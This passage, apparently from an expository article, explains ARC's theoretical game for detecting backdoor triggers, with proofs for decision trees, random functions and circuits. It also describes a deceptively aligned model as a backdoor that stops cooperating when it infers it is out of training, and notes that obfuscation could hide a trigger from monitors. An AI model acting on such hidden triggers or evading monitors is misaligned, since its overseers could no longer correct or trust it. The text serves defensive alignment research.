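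They call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. The limit on ε is needed because no defender can win reliably once ε is near 1/d, however long it runs.

The definition also assumes that each function has a description of polynomial length, say R bits. The class then has at most 2ᴿ functions, so d is at most R. A defender with unlimited time loses with probability below 15dε, which is less than δ once ε is below δ/(15R). Such a defender can therefore protect every class of this kind, so if one is not efficiently defendable, the only reason is running time.

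### Learning is enough, but it is not always necessary

Any class that a polynomial-time algorithm can PAC-learn is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote, with the fast learner in place of the one-inclusion strategy. It runs the learner with error and failure probability each at most δ/12, so each prediction at a new random input is wrong with probability at most δ/6. For δ = 0.01, the proof requires 922 votes. The defender then loses at most 0.5% of games to prediction errors and slightly less than another 0.5% to misleading samples.

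The more examples the learner needs, the smaller ε has to be. In the one-string class, the simple learner that remembers a marked string if it sees one needs about 8,500 examples to meet these targets. At most one run in five may include an input that the attacker changed, so ε can be at most about 1/42,500.

The converse fails, and the counterexample is a class of random functions. The functions are the rows of a table of random bits with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, where each column is an input. Any two rows differ in about half their entries. For small ε the attacker has no valid backdoor, and a defender that accepts everything wins. The proof covers every distribution the attacker might choose, not just the uniform one. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, with overwhelming probability over the table, even a learner that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps fails to learn the class.

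The paper acknowledges that a defense is not very interesting if it works only because the attacker has no backdoor available. It therefore extends the class by letting each function override one entry of its row and recording the position of the override in the function's description. Under the uniform distribution, the attacker can now always find a backdoor that changes at most two inputs. The defender reads the override's position from the description and rejects if it matches the given input. The extended class is still too hard to learn.

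The table takes up exponential space, so the example needs a random oracle, an idealized source that returns any entry on request. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function, which computes random-looking bits from a short key, could replace the table if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The obstacle is that two different keys might produce very similar functions, which would give the attacker a valid backdoor. As of December 2026, the conjecture still appears to be open.

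### Small decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class, and defense is much faster than learning on them. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right on the result, and ends at a leaf labeled 0 or 1. Suppose inputs are uniform and every tree in the class has at most s leaves. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree tests on the way to it, so a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

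The defender follows the input x′ through the given tree f′ and notes the depth k of the leaf that x′ reaches. The defender rejects x′ if 2⁻ᵏ is at most δ/s, and accepts it otherwise. Christiano and colleagues prove that this strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below δ²/s².

With 100 leaves and δ = 0.01, the cutoff δ/s is 1/10,000 and ε must be below 10⁻⁸. A leaf at depth 13 has probability 1/8,192 and a leaf at depth 14 has probability 1/16,384, so the defender rejects when the input reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more.

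If the coin lands heads, the defender has f and a random input, and it makes a mistake only if the input reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more. There are at most 100 such leaves, and the input reaches each one with probability at most 1/16,384, so the chance of a mistake is at most 0.61%.

On tails, the defender holds f* and the trigger x*. Consider all the inputs that reach the same leaf as x* in f and also the same leaf as x* in f*. Each tree gives a single output on all of them. The two outputs differ at x*, so they differ on the whole set, and its probability can be at most ε. An input belongs to the set if it matches x* on every bit that either tree tests along its path. The number of these bits is at most the sum of the two depths, so

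2^−(depth in f + depth in f*) ≤ ε < 10⁻⁸.

The two depths must therefore add up to at least 27. The trigger is a random input chosen after f, so its leaf in f has a depth of at most 13 with probability 99.39%. When it does, its leaf in f* has a depth of at least 14, and the defender rejects. Overall, the defender wins at least 99.39% of games.

In the simplest backdoor, f always outputs 0 and the backdoored tree outputs 1 on fewer than one input in 100 million. That tree has to test at least 27 bits before it reaches a leaf that outputs 1, so the defender can detect the trigger by the length of its path. The attacker can't count on avoiding this by choosing an f that already tests many bits at the trigger, because it has to commit to f before it knows the trigger, and a tree with 100 leaves can have long paths for only a small fraction of inputs.

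The proof calculates the probability of the set from the number of bits tested, which requires the inputs to be uniform, or at least their bits to be independent. Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns small trees from uniform random examples. But fast algorithms exist for a learner that can choose its own inputs. A defender that has the tree can evaluate it on any input, so a learning-based defense was already available. The depth rule needs no samples and takes about as long as one evaluation of the tree.

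### Circuits and formulas

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (a way of rewriting circuits that hides how they work) both exist, then polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable, even though their VC dimension is polynomial. The proof applies even when the backdoor changes the circuit's output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, a case where a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

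Circuits of logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to Boolean formulas of polynomial size, lie between trees and general circuits. If computing cube roots in modular arithmetic is as hard as is commonly assumed, no fast algorithm can PAC-learn them. Christiano and colleagues ask whether these circuits are still efficiently defendable. The paper has no natural example of a class that a fast defender can protect but a fast learner cannot learn, and these circuits would be one if the answer is yes. This question also appears to have no published answer yet.

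### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

In the analogy that motivated the Alignment Research Center, each part of the game has a counterpart in deceptive alignment.

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The training process |
| Distribution D | The training distribution |
| Original function f | A fully cooperative model |
| Backdoored function f* | A deceptively aligned model |
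| Trigger x* | An input on which that model stops cooperating |

Nobody plants the backdoor in this case, but ARC treats ordinary training as if it were an adversary because it is hard to predict what training will produce. Judging inputs one at a time also fits the analogy, since a developer can run a monitor alongside a deployed model.

ARC argues that training would remove frequent misbehavior, but this shows only that ε is unlikely to be much larger than 1/d. The defender needs ε to be much smaller than 1/d.

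With d = 1 million and a training set of 1 million examples, a network that misbehaves on one input in a million would do so about once during training, and would have a 37% chance of never doing so. Training could easily leave the misbehavior uncorrected, and at this rate, ε = 1/d, the shattered-set attack reduces the defender to guessing. For the vote to guarantee 99%, ε would have to be at most one in 1.5 billion. The training set would need 1.5 billion examples, or 1,500 for each unit of d, before misbehavior at that rate would be expected to appear once.

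ARC's estimate of d as the number of parameters is also uncertain. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved in 2019 that the VC dimension of piecewise linear networks with W parameters and L layers can be as large as roughly W × L × log W, which is far more than W in a deep network. But their result allows weights of unlimited precision. If each weight has 16 bits, the network can compute at most 2^(16W) different functions, so d is at most 16W. ARC's estimate is then too low by at most a factor of 16, but the threshold for ε could drop by the same factor.

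ARC calls VC bounds for neural networks "notoriously weak", since networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds suggest. It adds that the defender would benefit too, because its defense consists of learning. If k examples are enough to relearn the model, the vote can tolerate an ε of about 1/(5k), whatever d is. But if training on N examples leaves ε near 1/N, each run has to relearn the model from only about N/5 examples. VC theory does not settle whether a network can do this accurately enough, which is an empirical question.

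### ARC's objections to its own analogy

Even a tiny ε would not be enough if the trigger is not drawn at random from D. A deceptively aligned model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, for example by noticing signs that it is no longer in training. Inputs with such signs may be extremely rare under D, or absent from it. The vote's error bound holds only on average over inputs from D, so it does not guarantee that the vote is correct on them.

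Relearning the model may also recreate the deception, because the defender trains new models on the suspect model's outputs by much the same process that made that model deceptive. If the new models are deceptive in the same way, they agree with the suspect model on the trigger and the defender accepts the input. More votes would not help, because all the runs would make the same mistake.

ARC has similar doubts about other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one, because deceptive strategies might be the "normal" ones if they are simpler or more general than the alternatives. ARC is a little more hopeful about the defense that draws one function from a Boltzmann distribution around f′. A developer might approximate this by randomly perturbing the model's parameters, without training a new model from scratch.

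The result on circuits matters because circuits can express essentially anything neural networks can. ARC thinks it unlikely that ordinary training would produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are already very hard to understand, so a trigger could be hidden in one without it. However, the attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender with the key could easily recognize the trigger. Developers can observe the whole training process, which may give them a comparable advantage.

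### Other versions of the game

ARC suggests several ways to replace the random trigger with a more realistic restriction. The attacker could choose any trigger that meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The attacker could also have limited computing power, or have to show the defender a record of its computations, much as a developer can watch training. The original function could also come from a learning algorithm run on a dataset. If the attacker may alter part of that dataset, the game becomes data poisoning.

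A different change makes circuits defendable. In the LessWrong post *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, the defender can obtain correct values of the clean function on n³ random inputs before deployment, and can question an AI that has unlimited computing power but may be lying. A function that differs from the clean one on at least 1/n of inputs matches all n³ values with probability of only about e^(−n²). If n² bits describe each function in the class, there are at most 2^(n²) functions, so probably none that differ this much match every value.

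The AI can list the survivors, which the defender cannot do. It can also prove claims about their number through an exchange in which a false claim would almost certainly fail. The defender flags an input unless the AI proves that nearly all the survivors give the same output on it as the deployed model. This catches the trigger with probability above 98%. However, the AI has to perform enormous computations and remain available after deployment, and the trigger must still be random.

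ARC is more hopeful about what it calls mechanistic defenses, which examine how a model computes its output on the given input. The depth rule for decision trees is an example. A mechanistic defense might recognize how a model infers that it is in training, even if the trigger was not random.

An example by Thomas Read shows that the obvious version of this idea, checking whether a formula's gates receive unusual combinations of 0s and 1s on the suspect input, fails for Boolean formulas. Read starts from a formula that outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. He then constructs a backdoored formula whose output differs only on the string of all 1s followed by a single 0. With 30 bits, this backdoor affects about one input in a billion. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination with probability at least 1/8, so nothing at the trigger looks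 unusual. The same function can be written with a part that outputs 1 only when the first 29 bits are all 1, and in that form the trigger does look unusual. A defense for formulas might therefore need to rewrite them first.

In 2026, ARC is pursuing the broader goal of predicting a network's behavior from its structure. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat random sampling on wide networks with random weights.

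### Removing backdoors without detecting them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the input, which ARC's game cannot allow, but it assumes that the attacker does not control the true labels and that these labels have a known structure. The defender uses this structure to compute a clean answer without having to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

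In *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) explains the idea with a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes. To add 595 and 1,431 safely, a user picks a random number r and has the calculator add 595 + r and 1,431 − r. The user repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common answer, which is the right sum even if the calculator always gets 595 + 1,431 wrong.

The same trick works for polynomials. Suppose the true labels follow a quadratic polynomial in many variables, with arithmetic modulo a large prime, and the model is wrong on at most one input in nine. To find the correct value at x*, the defender draws a random line through x* and evaluates the model at three other points on it. Each point, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so all three values are correct with probability at least 2/3. On the line, the polynomial is a quadratic in one variable, so three correct values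 determine its value at x*. A majority vote over many lines makes an error very unlikely. The method works for any x* the attacker chooses, because the randomness is now in the defender's queries.

When the labels are close to a linear function of n real variables, the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needs no clean samples, and the number of queries it makes to the model does not depend on n. Learning such a function from scratch takes on the order of n samples. However, in the basic version of the method, small errors in the model can grow by a factor of about n. Their goal is also more modest than ARC's. The corrected labels must be accurate on average and almost independent of what the attacker did, whereas ARC's defender must work out the original function's exact value at the trigger. Without some assumption about structure, the method cannot do better than learning from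 clean samples.

The case for working around a backdoor has grown stronger since then. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed that the trainer of certain deep networks can plant a backdoor that an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly detect from the weights alone. This does not contradict ARC's theorem, because ARC's defender also receives the input on which the model may be misbehaving.

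Both situations arise in the one-string class on ten-bit strings, with uniform inputs. If the attacker picks f at random, f and f* each mark a random string, so a defender that sees only the function can do no better than guess at random. A defender that also sees the input wins 1,023 games in 1,024.
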